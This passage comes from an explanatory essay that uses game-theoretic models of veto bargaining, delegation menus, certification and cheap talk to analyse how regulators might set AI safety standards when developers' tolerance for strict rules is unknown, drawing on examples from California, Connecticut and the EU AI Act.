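Many regulators would see it differently. Suppose the regulator's loss is (1 − x)². Having no rule then costs it 1, the pooled standard costs 0.36, and the strict one costs 0.01. The regulator is now risking 0.64 to win 0.35, so it needs much better odds:

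1 − 0.99p < 0.36, which means p > 0.64/0.99, or about 0.65

If p is 0.55, two regulators could agree on every fact about the industry and still propose very different rules. The same is true when v can be anything from 0 to 0.5. The best standard falls from 0.5 to about 0.42 because the regulator gives up some strictness for a better chance of getting a standard accepted.

*Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2021) studies a very similar situation, in which the status quo is 0, the proposer wants 1 and the veto player's ideal point is hidden. It proves that a more risk-averse proposer compromises more, but by widening a menu of options rather than lowering a single standard.

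Whether a regulator should be this averse to failure depends on how much good the first steps do. Without mandatory incident reports, a government may learn about a dangerous model only from the newspapers. Requiring reports lets it at least react, and adding a power to block releases might help less than the reports did. If so, the first 0.4 of strictness is worth more than the next 0.5, and the pooled standard is attractive.

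But if only the power to stop a release would prevent a catastrophe, a rule without that power might achieve almost nothing. A regulator that valued strictness at x² would get 0.16 from the pooled standard and 0.81 from the strict one, so it would gamble on the strict one whenever p was above about 0.2. MichaelDickens (2026), in *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, leans towards this view. Dickens is mainly worried about human extinction, and thinks weak rules are unlikely to prevent it on their own and strong ones are "a lot better". Dickens is still glad when weak rules pass.

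So the regulator can't make the choice from p alone. With the same two developers, the cut-off is 0.2, 0.44 or 0.65, depending on how much the regulator values partial safety. People disagree about that value at least as much as they disagree about what companies would tolerate.

A politician may also have private reasons to propose a rule that will fail. Cameron and McCarty describe "blame-game" vetoes, in which Congress sends the president a bill it expects the president to reject, so that voters will think the president extreme. A legislator could do the same to an AI company. We could then infer very little about the legislator's estimate of p from the failure of a strict bill.

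### When any of five developers can block

A national standard covers several companies at once. Suppose there are five, each moderate with probability 0.8, and that knowing one company's type tells the regulator nothing about the others. If any one of them can block the rule, the strict standard passes only if all five are moderate:

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

With five developers, the standard that only moderates accept is worth 0.9 × 0.33, or about 0.29. With a single developer and the same p, it would be worth 0.72. The pooled standard is worth 0.4 in both cases because every developer accepts it. The regulator should therefore switch to the pooled standard when there are five companies instead of one, even though each company is still probably moderate.

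The gamble is less likely to succeed when there are more developers. With five, it is justified only if p is above 0.85, and with ten, only if p is above 0.92. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American frontier developers at five to ten. A regulator can reduce the number that matter by exempting smaller developers, which then have less reason to fight the standard. California's $500 million revenue threshold for its heavier duties may have this effect, whatever its purpose.

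If a rule needs only a majority, the strict standard passes even when one or two of the five companies are extreme. At least three are moderate with probability 0.94, so the strict standard is worth about 0.85, more than double the pooled one, and it is the better choice once p is above 0.47. If it takes two objectors to block a rule, the strict standard passes with probability 0.74 and is worth 0.66. The case for the pooled standard in this example therefore depends almost entirely on a single company being able to block the rule.

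According to Evdokimov, a proposer who needs more votes generally has to satisfy voters further from its own position, rather than aiming only at the closest ones. This can reverse if the proposer is allowed to revise a rejected offer.

No law gives AI companies a vote, so neither unanimity nor majority rule describes their influence exactly. Unanimity is closer if a single company can delay a law in court or has influence with the governor. Majority rule is closer if companies mostly act through a trade association that won't fight a law without broad support among its members. California's SB 1047 doesn't help decide between the two. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it lukewarm support, so a vote among those five would have failed under either rule.

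The calculation also depends heavily on the companies' types being independent. If all five were always of the same type, the strict standard would pass with probability 0.8 and be worth 0.72, just as with one company. Real developers fall between these two cases. They compete in the same market and read the same news, and an alarming new model could move all of them towards stricter rules at once, but their public positions have often differed. A regulator deciding whether to gamble on the strict standard should therefore find out how similarly the developers think, as well as how many seem moderate.

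### Whether a weak standard can do harm

The case for the pooled standard assumes that a weak rule is better than none. MichaelDickens agrees on balance but lists some drawbacks, including the risk that politicians who have passed one law lose interest in passing another. Dickens looked for evidence on whether small reforms lead to larger ones and found it inconclusive.

A more specific worry from veto bargaining is that once a standard is law, it becomes the reversion point for the next proposal. In Cameron and McCarty's general version of the formula, a developer whose ideal point v is above the existing rule q accepts anything from q up to 2v − q. If v is below q, the developer refuses any tightening but would accept a weaker rule, down to 2v − q.

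| Existing rule | Extreme developer (v = 0.2) accepts up to | Moderate developer (v = 0.45) accepts up to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A moderate developer that would have accepted a standard of 0.9 over no standard will accept at most 0.5 once a standard of 0.4 is in place. The 0.4 standard is already close to what it prefers, so the regulator has little left to threaten it with. A regulator that settles for the pooled standard gets a rule that both types accept now, but gives up most of its leverage over the developers that would have accepted more.

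The bottom row applies to companies that face strict state laws and want Congress to override them. Both developers would accept any federal replacement between 0.3 and 0.6, and the extreme developer would support a federal rule of 0.5, which it would have opposed without the state laws.

Romer and Rosenthal's work suggests a possible way to regain the lost leverage. In the 1970s Congress was considering bills that would end federal programmes unless legislators renewed them, in the hope of cutting waste. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies running popular programmes, because legislators who rejected an agency's budget would be left with no programme at all. By the same logic, an expiry date on a safety law would bring back the threat of having no rule. But it could also leave the country with no rule, so a regulator that fears total failure should hesitate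 to use it.

A weak standard is a poor stepping stone to a stronger one, and it can also be worse than no standard while it lasts. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how. In its analysis, an upstream company develops a general-purpose model and a downstream company adapts it, for instance to summarise doctors' notes. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue. Each company pays for the safety it adds.

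In their worked example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and a company that adds an amount of safety pays the square of that amount. (These levels are not the x of the running example.) Without regulation, the companies split the revenue equally. Each then adds 0.25, because adding more would raise its costs by more than its revenue. Final safety is 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

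Now a regulator requires the downstream company to deliver safety of at least 0.49. Although the product is already at 0.50, the rule changes how much safety work the upstream company can leave to the downstream company. Before, if the upstream company did less, the downstream company would still add only 0.25, and the product would be less safe and earn less. Under the rule, the downstream company must make up any shortfall below 0.49 or leave the market.

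If the equal split stayed in place, the upstream company would add no safety. The downstream company would have to supply all 0.49, spending 0.2401 of its 0.245 revenue, which would leave it just enough profit to stay. Laufer and colleagues let the companies renegotiate the split to maximise their joint profit. The upstream company then takes about 88% of the revenue, each company adds 0.245 of safety, and the downstream company makes no profit. Either way, final safety is 0.49, lower than it was with no rule.

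The same formulas allow safety to fall by much more than 0.01. With the equal split held fixed, any floor between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to the floor's level, so a floor of 0.38 would reduce safety by nearly a quarter. If the floor is below 0.375, the upstream company earns more by carrying on as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that a floor that lowers safety exists whenever safety is the only thing the companies invest in, costs follow this squared pattern, and both companies get a share of the revenue.

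They also prove that a floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire. A regulator can do even better by setting a floor for each company. If the upstream company must reach 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies prefer this outcome to the unregulated one, but without a law neither could trust the other to do its part.

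Laufer and colleagues' model has no hidden types. Everyone, including the regulator, knows everyone's costs, and the weak floor still backfires. This problem is therefore separate from the choice between 0.4 and 0.9, though the two could occur together. A pooled standard has to be tolerable to the most reluctant developer, so it may be lower than what the industry already does, which is where floors backfire.

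Whether the standard backfires depends on who must obey it. The laws of California, New York and Illinois place their duties on frontier developers, who are upstream, while the EU's AI Act places duties on both upstream and downstream companies. In an illustration with one upstream and three downstream companies, Laufer and colleagues found that regulating only the upstream company made all three products slightly safer. Laufer cautions in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

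The model also fits some risks better than others. Its companies add safety without a law because customers pay for it, and the floor does harm by letting one of them stop. A hospital will pay for software that summarises notes accurately, but it is much less likely to pay extra for an AI model that is harder to use in making a biological weapon, since the victims would mostly be strangers. If nobody pays for a kind of safety, the companies in the model supply none of it, so even a very weak floor can only help.

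## Letting developers choose between compliance routes

The regulator has to choose between 0.4 and 0.9 only because it is writing one standard for everyone. It could instead offer a menu of compliance routes that differ in strictness and let each developer pick one. Each developer picks based on what it knows about itself, so the regulator can benefit from information it doesn't have.

The obvious menu gives each developer a route it would accept if nothing else were on offer, but it fails because the moderate developer prefers the route intended for the extreme one. Suppose the regulator offers a route of 0.4 for the extreme developer and 0.9 for the moderate developer. The moderate developer's ideal point is 0.45, which is 0.05 away from the first route and 0.45 away from the second. Both developers therefore take 0.4, and the regulator gains nothing over the pooled standard.

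A route of 0.5 is also 0.05 away from the moderate developer's ideal point, but on the stricter side. If the regulator offers 0.4 and 0.5, the moderate developer is just willing to take 0.5, and at 0.49 it would clearly prefer the stricter route. The extreme developer still takes 0.4. If p is again the chance that the developer is moderate, average strictness is

0.4(1 − p) + 0.5p = 0.4 + 0.1p

This menu is better for the regulator than the pooled standard whenever p is above zero, and it leaves both developers just as well off. It works because the menu omits the moderate developer's ideal point, 0.45, so that developer has to go a little higher or a little lower. The regulator also risks nothing by adding the stricter route. If it has misjudged the moderate developer, whose ideal point is really 0.42, the developer takes 0.4, as it would have without that route.

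### How lenient the lenient route should be

The regulator can get more than 0.5 from the moderate developer by making the other route weaker. Let e be the strictness of the lenient route, which can be anything from 0 to 0.4 because the extreme developer accepts all of those. The lenient route falls short of the moderate developer's ideal point by 0.45 − e. The moderate developer therefore accepts a strict route up to the same distance above its ideal point:

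0.45 + (0.45 − e) = 0.9 − e

So the best menus have the form (e, 0.9 − e), and the regulator can add 0.1 to the strict route for each 0.1 it takes off the lenient one. This works only because the moderate developer wants some regulation and dislikes a route that is too weak. The extreme developer always prefers e, which is closer to its ideal point of 0.2.

For a regulator that values every bit of strictness equally, the menu is worth

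(1 − p)e + p(0.9 − e) = 0.9p + (1 − 2p)e

If p is below 0.5, the last term grows with e, so the regulator chooses e = 0.4 and the routes are 0.4 and 0.5. If p is above 0.5, it chooses e = 0 and the routes are 0 and 0.9. A route of 0 is the same as having no rule, so this menu is the strict standard of 0.9 with a right to refuse it. With a single standard, the regulator switched from the compromise to the strict standard at p = 0.44. The menu makes compromise more valuable, so the regulator now switches at p = 0.5.

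A regulator that is more worried about ending up with nothing will often choose something in between. If its loss is (1 − x)², its average loss from the menu is

(1 − p)(1 − e)² + p(0.1 + e)²

Setting the derivative with respect to e to zero gives

e = 1 − 1.1p

This formula holds for p between about 0.55 and 0.91. Below that range the regulator keeps e at 0.4, and above it the regulator sets e to 0.

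| Chance that the developer is moderate | Lenient route | Strict route | Average loss with the menu | Average loss with the best single standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.305 | 0.360 (pooled) |
| 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.290 | 0.360 (pooled) |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.254 | 0.307 (strict) |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.194 | 0.208 (strict) |

At p = 0.7, a regulator restricted to one standard would propose 0.9 and get nothing 30% of the time. With the menu, it always gets at least 0.23.

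That 0.23 may be hard to defend in public. The extreme developer would have tolerated 0.4, but the regulator requires only a little more than half of that so that the lenient route will tempt the moderate developer less. A newspaper could fairly report that the least careful company got the weakest rule and that the more careful company bore the burden.

The moderate developer still keeps some of its information rent. Measured against having no rule, the rent under the menu is

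0.45² − (0.45 − e)² = 0.9e − e²

With routes of 0.4 and 0.5, the rent is 0.2, the same as under the pooled standard. It falls to about 0.15 at p = 0.7 and disappears when e is 0. The extreme developer got no rent from the pooled standard but gets about 0.04 at p = 0.7, because a rule of 0.23 is almost exactly what it wants.

### When ideal points can lie anywhere

No regulator will know that the only possible ideal points are 0.2 and 0.45. Kartik and colleagues worked out the best menu when the ideal point can be anywhere in a range that includes every value from 0 to 1. They assume that the proposer's gains from extra strictness never increase as strictness rises. They don't discuss AI, so applying their model to a regulator and a developer is an inference. The best menu depends mainly on how common the different ideal points are.

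If developers become steadily rarer as their ideal points rise from 0 to 1, the regulator should let each developer choose any standard in that range. Kartik and colleagues call this full delegation. To see why it can be the best choice, suppose the regulator removes every option between 0.2 and 0.4. Developers with ideal points between 0.2 and 0.3 drop to 0.2, and those between 0.3 and 0.4 move up to 0.4. If the first group is larger, average strictness falls. Removing options helped with two known types because the regulator knew that developers near the gap would move up, which it no longer knows here.

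Suppose again that ideal points are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. For a regulator that values each increase in strictness equally, the best single standard was 0.5, which half of developers refuse, so average strictness is 0.25. Full delegation gives the same average, but no developer refuses. A regulator with the squared loss prefers full delegation, with an average loss of 0.58 against 0.62 for its best single standard. More generally, a sufficiently risk-averse regulator should choose full delegation whatever the distribution, provided that some developers want no rule at all. But if even the most reluctant developer has an ideal point of 0.2, a minimum standard of 0.4 is better than full delegation.

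The opposite policy, no compromise, offers only the full-strength rule. It is the best choice if willing developers are more common than reluctant ones throughout the range and the regulator values each increase in strictness equally. Removing an option then moves more developers up than down, so the regulator should remove everything below 1. But a regulator with the squared loss should never offer only the full-strength rule, because its loss from a rule of 0.99 is just 0.0001 higher, and some developers that would refuse 1 will accept 0.99.

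Interval delegation falls between these two policies. The regulator sets a minimum standard, c, and lets developers choose anything from c to 1. Developers with ideal points below c/2 refuse, those between c/2 and c accept the minimum, and those above c follow their own ideal standard. This is the best menu if ideal points follow a bell curve or one of many other single-peaked distributions, and the regulator's loss is linear, squared or a mixture of the two. In one of Kartik and colleagues' examples, the bell curve is centred on 0.45. As the curve narrows, the regulator becomes surer of the developer's type and the best minimum rises towards 0.9, which is what a regulator would demand from a developer whose ideal point was known to be 0.45.

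The best minimum also rises when developers are more likely to share the regulator's aims, so a friendlier industry should get less freedom. In the usual theory of delegation, which the economist Bengt Holmström developed, shared aims lead to more freedom. A manager lets an employee decide because the employee knows something useful, and this is safer if they want the same thing. In veto bargaining, the proposer gives freedom only to avoid a refusal, and a friendly developer is less likely to refuse. AI regulators have both reasons to give freedom. Cedar, the company that thinks the danger is small, may refuse a strict rule, and it may also know more about its own models than the regulator does.

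Kartik and colleagues give the example of a 2007 bill to fund the Iraq war. Congress included a deadline of April 2008 for withdrawing US troops, and President Bush vetoed the bill. The version that became law replaced the deadline with vague measures of progress, which left Bush more freedom. But legislatures also give presidents discretion because presidents know more about running a war, so it is hard to tell whether a legislature is trying to avoid a veto or to make use of the president's knowledge.

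### What the regulator has to promise

A developer reveals its type by choosing a route, which gives the regulator a reason to change the menu afterwards. A moderate developer that takes 0.5 has shown that it would accept 0.9 if the alternative were no rule. If the regulator can withdraw both routes before the law takes effect, it will want to withdraw them and demand 0.9. A moderate developer that expects this will take 0.4 to avoid revealing its type.

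Suppose the law is already in force, and the regulator has the squared loss and believed p to be 0.8, so the routes are 0.12 and 0.78. Once a developer has taken the lenient route, 0.12, the regulator knows that it is extreme. The regulator also knows that this developer would accept up to 0.28, which is as far above its ideal point as 0.12 is below, and would like to propose 0.28. But if the moderate developer foresees this, it will prefer the lenient route too, because 0.28 is much closer to its ideal point of 0.45 than 0.78 is. The menu works only if the regulator can promise not to tighten the lenient route, even when both sides would agree to it.

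The regulator must also be able to commit to making no new offer after a developer refuses, because a minimum standard puts pressure on a reluctant developer only if that developer doesn't expect a softer offer later. Kartik and colleagues assume that the proposer can keep this commitment. They think the assumption matters least under full delegation, since developers already have every option they might hold out for. It is less clear whether a series of separate offers could achieve the same result as a menu, and this may depend on how patient the two sides are.

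Legislatures find these promises hard to keep because no legislature can bind the next one. The FRONTIER Act would block some stricter state laws, which would give developers some assurance about the states but none about a future Congress.

### Companies that choose differently

A menu also weakens one reluctant company's veto over a national rule. In the earlier example with five companies, each moderate with probability 0.8, the strict standard gave an average strictness of only 0.29 because any one company could block it. If each company can instead choose between 0.9 and no rule, an extreme company has no reason to block the law, because it can choose no rule. Average strictness is then 0.72, compared with 0.4 under the pooled standard.

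The average may be the wrong measure, though, because one careless company could cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of the five companies ends up with no rule is about two in three. A regulator that judges a law by its least regulated company should prefer routes of 0.4 and 0.5, which keep every company at 0.4 or above. But by that measure, the menu is better than the pooled standard only when all five companies are moderate.

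Competition can also distort the choice. A company may want a standard of 0.45 only if its rivals face it too, but choosing from a menu binds only the company itself. If the prospect of less regulated rivals lowers its ideal point from 0.45 to 0.35, it takes 0.4 and leaves the 0.5 route unused. A menu is therefore likely to work better when a company's choice has little effect on how fast it can release models, and worse when companies are competing closely.

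### Where AI law already offers a choice

Some AI laws resemble these menus, although nobody seems to have designed them that way. California's SB 53 is close to full delegation, since each large developer writes the safety framework it must then follow. The main difference is that a developer can later weaken its framework if it publishes a justification, so its choice doesn't bind it for long. The FRONTIER Act would add federal minimum requirements for frameworks, which would turn full delegation into interval delegation.

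The EU offers a more explicit choice. Its AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. A provider can show that it meets them by signing a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, and its chapter on safety and security is for the few whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that one of the safety commitments requires a signatory to decide who in the company oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is being done. The signatory must also give those people enough money, staff, information and computing power.

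Most leading Western developers signed the Code. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed all of it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and TechInformed reported that it called the rest "overreach". No Chinese company was among the first signatories. Meta refused to sign any of it and, according to Euronews (2025), argued that the Code would hold back innovation and that Europe had the wrong approach to AI.

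Meta still has to obey the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign the Code must report what it does instead and explain why that is enough, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's point by point. It may also get more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about how it complies. The same applies to xAI for transparency and copyright. By contrast, the Commission said it would treat a signatory that could not carry out every commitment immediately as acting in good faith.

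The menu model's routes differ in strictness, and a developer that refuses them all faces no rule. The EU's routes instead lead to the same legal duties and differ in how a company proves it has met them. If anything, the Commission has made the route outside the Code more troublesome, so it is pushing developers towards the Code rather than sorting them between the two routes. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

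The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how strict a safety rule each company wants. xAI accepted the safety chapter and objected to the others, so its partial refusal is not evidence of how strict a safety rule it wants. Meta may want weaker safety rules, dislike the copyright chapter, or think it can satisfy the Act with less than the Code requires. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disagreed about California's SB 1047 but all signed the same Code.

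A signature also binds a company less than a choice does in the model, since a signatory can withdraw at any time. The Commission's commitment fits the model better. It will review the Code at least every two years and invite signatories to sign any new version, so it can't make the text they signed stricter without asking them again.

How strictly the Code binds a provider that signs it depends partly on the provider. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act gives providers wide discretion and involves industry in setting standards, and that both could dilute the limits on AI agents. The first year was also a poor test, because the EU's AI Office could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, writes in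 *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office now expects providers to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way.

### Paying developers to choose a stricter route

Kartik and colleagues' menus contain only policies, but a government can also attach a reward to the stricter route. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposed that the government authorise private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Developers would choose whether to take part, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models.

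A simple extension of the running example shows what such a reward can buy. Suppose that no law applies and that the moderate developer already holds itself to 0.45. It won't accept a stricter certificate for nothing, because it can have its favourite standard without one. If legal protection is worth s to it, it accepts any certificate of strictness b for which

(b − 0.45)² ≤ s, which means b ≤ 0.45 + √s

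Protection worth 0.04 raises the limit to 0.65, and protection worth 0.16 raises it to 0.85. Doubling the extra strictness therefore requires protection worth four times as much. An extreme developer that holds itself to 0.2 and values the protection at 0.04 accepts a standard no stricter than 0.4.

This formula leaves out the reward's drawbacks. People injured through misuse of a certified model might find it harder to win compensation. The developer may also have held itself to 0.45 partly because it feared being sued, and the reward could weaken that fear.

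California's SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from liability, failed in 2026. Connecticut passed a much weaker version the same year. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) sets up a pilot in which the state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations to assess AI models for developers that volunteer. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) describes a second bill, also enacted, that replaced this part of the act with "substantially similar" provisions. Under the original text, the pilot ends in June 2030.

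A verified company gets one legal benefit in Connecticut. If it is sued for personal injury or property damage involving a risk that the verification covered, it can show the court its verification. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency, and it loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or ignored a correction the verifier required. Fathom, the nonprofit that campaigned for the pilot, calls this "a meaningful market incentive". Going by the formula, a small reward should allow only a little extra strictness, and a frontier developer with expensive lawyers may not think verification is worth the trouble.

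### Will developers pick the most lenient certifier?

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under these schemes developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers. A strict certifier could lose customers to a more lenient rival.

The running example supports the objection. Suppose several certifiers compete, each sets its own standard, and every certificate earns the same protection, worth 0.04. The moderate developer goes to a certifier whose standard is 0.45 and the extreme developer to one whose standard is 0.2, so both receive the protection without changing what they do.

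The government can prevent this by setting a minimum standard for all certifiers, but it then has to choose the minimum without knowing the developer's type, so competition between certifiers doesn't remove the original gamble. A minimum of 0.4 raises the extreme developer from 0.2 to 0.4 and leaves the moderate one at 0.45. A minimum of 0.65 raises the moderate developer to 0.65, but the extreme one drops out and stays at 0.2. For a regulator that values each increase in strictness equally, the higher minimum is better only if p is above 0.5.

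Giving more protection for stricter certificates would work better, because a developer that shopped around for a lenient certifier would get less. Connecticut does this in one respect, since a verification helps a company only in cases about the risks it covered. But a lenient check of a given risk helps as much as a demanding one if the state has approved both.

Much therefore depends on how well the state supervises the verifiers. In Connecticut, each applicant to become a verifier proposes a definition of acceptable risk and explains how it will avoid conflicts of interest. The department decides whom to approve and sets minimum standards for verification and auditing. It can also remove a verifier if its process is ineffective or misleading, or if a serious flaw in its methods let a verified model cause the kind of harm those methods were supposed to prevent.

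These powers should work reasonably well for common harms, because a careless verifier will soon have a bad record. They are much weaker against rare catastrophes, where a lenient verifier's record could look as good as a strict one's for years. Supporters of private certification argue that governments understand frontier AI too poorly to write good rules for it. If so, the department may struggle to tell whether a verifier's proposed level of risk is acceptable.

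AI Frontiers would require developers to buy liability insurance instead, so that whoever judges the risk loses money when the judgment is wrong. A smaller change would have the state assign each developer a certifier and collect the fee itself. Certifiers would then not lose customers by being strict, but the state would still have to decide how strict they should be.

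## What developers tell the regulator before the rule is written

A regulator usually hears from developers long before it proposes a rule. They testify to committees, answer consultations and meet officials in private, and they often discuss how strict a rule they could accept. They know the regulator will use what they say when it writes the rule.

In the running example, a regulator proposes a standard of 0.4 to a developer it believes is extreme and 0.9 to one it believes is moderate. The moderate developer (v = 0.45) loses 0.2025 at 0.9 and only 0.0025 at 0.4, so it has a strong reason to claim to be extreme. The extreme developer (v = 0.2) loses 0.04 whatever the regulator believes, so it won't spend anything to prove that it is extreme.

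The regulator would gain a lot from knowing which type of developer it faces. If the two types are equally likely, that knowledge would raise average strictness from 0.45 to 0.65.

Talk alone from these two developers can't change the regulator's proposal. If the regulator responded to "we can't accept more than 0.4" by proposing 0.4, both developers would say it, so the regulator would have no reason to listen. Cameron and McCarty call this a babbling equilibrium.

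### Veto threats

What developers say before the rule is written can inform the regulator when some developers are more willing than others to accept a standard. *Veto Threats* (Matthews, 1989) models a negotiation in which the party with the veto speaks first, the other side makes one proposal, and the first party accepts or refuses it. Economists call the opening statement cheap talk because it has no direct consequences and doesn't bind the speaker. Matthews was modelling legislatures, so applying the result to AI developers is an inference.

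Suppose there is a third, accommodating type of developer, with v = 0.8. It would accept the full-strength rule, which is only 0.2 above its ideal point. Suppose also that the developer has a 40% chance of being extreme, 30% of being moderate and 30% of being accommodating, and that the regulator values each increase in strictness equally. Without communication from the developer, the regulator proposes 0.9. The extreme type refuses, so average strictness is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54.

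If developers can talk to the regulator before it proposes a rule, the accommodating type can say that it would accept the full-strength rule, while the other two types threaten to refuse it. A regulator that hears a threat knows that the developer isn't accommodating. The chance that the developer is moderate is then 3/7 (about 0.43). This is just below the 0.44 cut-off for risking the strict standard, so the regulator proposes a standard of 0.4. Average strictness rises to 0.58, and no developer refuses.

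The accommodating developer tells the regulator the truth because it considers a standard of 0.4 too weak. It would still have preferred no communication, since the standard would then have been 0.9. The moderate developer gains the most because the regulator can't tell its threat from the extreme developer's.

This works only under certain conditions, as Cameron and McCarty explain. If the accommodating developer's ideal point were 0.65, it would make the threat too, because 0.65 is closer to 0.4 than to 1. The accommodating developer would also make the threat if moderate developers were common enough for the regulator to answer a threat with 0.9.

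Matthews proved that developers' statements can lead to at most two different proposals. Suppose they could lead to either a lower standard or a higher one. Only a developer whose ideal point is above the midpoint of the two will ask for the higher one, and such a developer would accept anything up to twice the midpoint, which is more than the higher standard. A regulator that heard this request would therefore propose a stricter standard, unless it was already proposing the full-strength rule. So the higher of any two proposals must be the full-strength rule, which means there cannot be a third.

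This also explains why talk fails in the original example. The friendlier message must lead to the full-strength rule, and only developers with ideal points of 0.5 or more would accept that. Cameron, Lapinski and Riemann (2000), in *Testing Formal Theories of Political Rhetoric*, note that talk can't work without such accommodating types. A continuous range of ideal points therefore lets talk convey some information only if the range extends far enough. If ideal points are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, talk is as useless as it is with two types.

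If developers' types are spread evenly between 0 and 1, talk can help a regulator whose loss is (1 − x)². Without talk, its best proposal is 2/3, which a third of developers refuse. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) calculates the same figure for a very similar case. With talk, developers above about 0.79 say they will accept the full-strength rule. The rest threaten to refuse it and get a proposal of about 0.59, which 29% of all developers refuse. The regulator's average loss falls from 0.41 to 0.38.

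That is a small improvement, partly because so many of the threats are bluffs. Developers between 0.5 and 0.79, who make up 29% of the total, would have accepted the full-strength rule, but the regulator can't distinguish them from developers that would refuse it. The regulator gets no improvement at all if it values each increase in strictness equally. Its answer to a threat is then strict enough to suit quite willing developers, so they start making threats too, until nobody sends the friendlier message.

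Matthews also notes the irony that developers only ever refuse the compromise. A developer that says it will accept the full-strength rule does accept it. The developers that refuse are those that made a threat and won too small a concession.

Cameron and colleagues tested Matthews's model on 443 US bills from 1945 to 1992, of which presidents signed 281 and vetoed 162. For each bill, they recorded whether the president had threatened a veto, whether Congress had made a concession, and what happened next. Matthews's model fitted the bills better than a rival model in which threats work because breaking a public pledge would hurt the president, and they concluded that threats affect what Congress passes. However, the study covers only bills that reached the president's desk. AI developers do much of their work before that stage, so a threat that stopped a bill in committee would not appear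 in such data.

### What a developer can prove

A developer can also show the regulator evidence. A theory developed in 1981 by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom predicts that all developers should then disclose what they know. For example, if sellers can prove the quality of their goods, the best seller does so to get a higher price. Buyers then think less of those who stay silent, so the next best seller discloses too, and so on down to the worst.

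This logic does not hold in veto bargaining. A developer with an ideal point of 0.5 or less gains nothing by proving its exact ideal point, because the regulator will then propose the strictest rule the developer would accept. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies what happens when a party with a veto can prove any true statement about its ideal point, however precise or vague, but can't lie.

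Suppose again that ideal points are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and that the regulator values each increase in strictness equally. Without evidence, its best single standard gives an average strictness of 0.25. Now suppose each developer proves which band it belongs to, where the top band runs from 0.25 to 0.5, the next from 0.125 to 0.25, and so on. The regulator does best by proposing each band's upper end, which every developer in the band accepts. Average strictness rises to 0.33, and no developer is worse off than without evidence.

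Talk without evidence couldn't achieve this, because a developer at 0.3 would claim to be in the second band to get a standard of 0.25 rather than 0.5. If it has to prove what it says, it can't make that claim. It could still prove something vaguer, such as that its ideal point is between 0.125 and 0.5. The regulator deters this by assuming the statement came from the most tolerant developer that could truthfully have made it, and proposing a rule to match.

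But other outcomes are just as stable. If the regulator is this suspicious of any incomplete proof, every developer may end up proving its exact ideal point. Average strictness is then 0.5, and developers are no better off than with no rule. Or developers may prove nothing, which leaves average strictness at 0.25. Ali and his co-authors show that disclosure can produce average payoffs arbitrarily close to those from any sorting of developers into groups, even a sorting by an intermediary who knew every ideal point. So evidence might help the regulator a lot or not at all, and the theory doesn't predict which.

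This result depends on there being many types, each of them fairly unlikely, and it can fail when there are only two. In the running example, the extreme developer could prove that it is extreme, but it would get a standard of 0.4 and gain nothing, so even a small legal bill would deter it. The regulator could pay the bill, or promise a standard of 0.38 to any developer that proves it is extreme, which would leave that developer slightly better off than with no rule. But once the developer has proved its type, the regulator will be tempted to go back to 0.4.

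Ali and colleagues don't discuss AI, so these examples of what an AI developer could prove are inferences. Of the three things that determine v in the earlier formula, the cost of complying is the easiest to document. Birch, the company with few safety staff and no secure test facility, could show its budget and payroll, records of how long past tests took, and contracts that penalise late delivery. Cedar, which thinks a catastrophe very unlikely, could hand over test records and internal forecasts, but these would show only what its staff had recorded, not what its managers believe.

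No document would prove that Alder cares more about speed than about harm to strangers, and Alder doesn't want to prove it. Neither documents nor audits can establish what a company will do when a rival releases a better model. A contract can help only by making it expensive for the company to break a promise.

Documents are also better at showing that something exists than that it doesn't. A company can prove that it paid an outside laboratory to test a model, but it would struggle to prove that it has no other test results. The company also controls much of the evidence. If the regulator sets a more lenient rule for companies with small safety teams, a company has a reason to keep its team small.

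A regulator can learn from the documents a developer withholds. If a developer says a rule would cost too much, and could easily show its accounts but doesn't, the regulator should suspect that cost isn't the main objection. This inference is weaker if the accounts contain trade secrets or might help someone sue the company.

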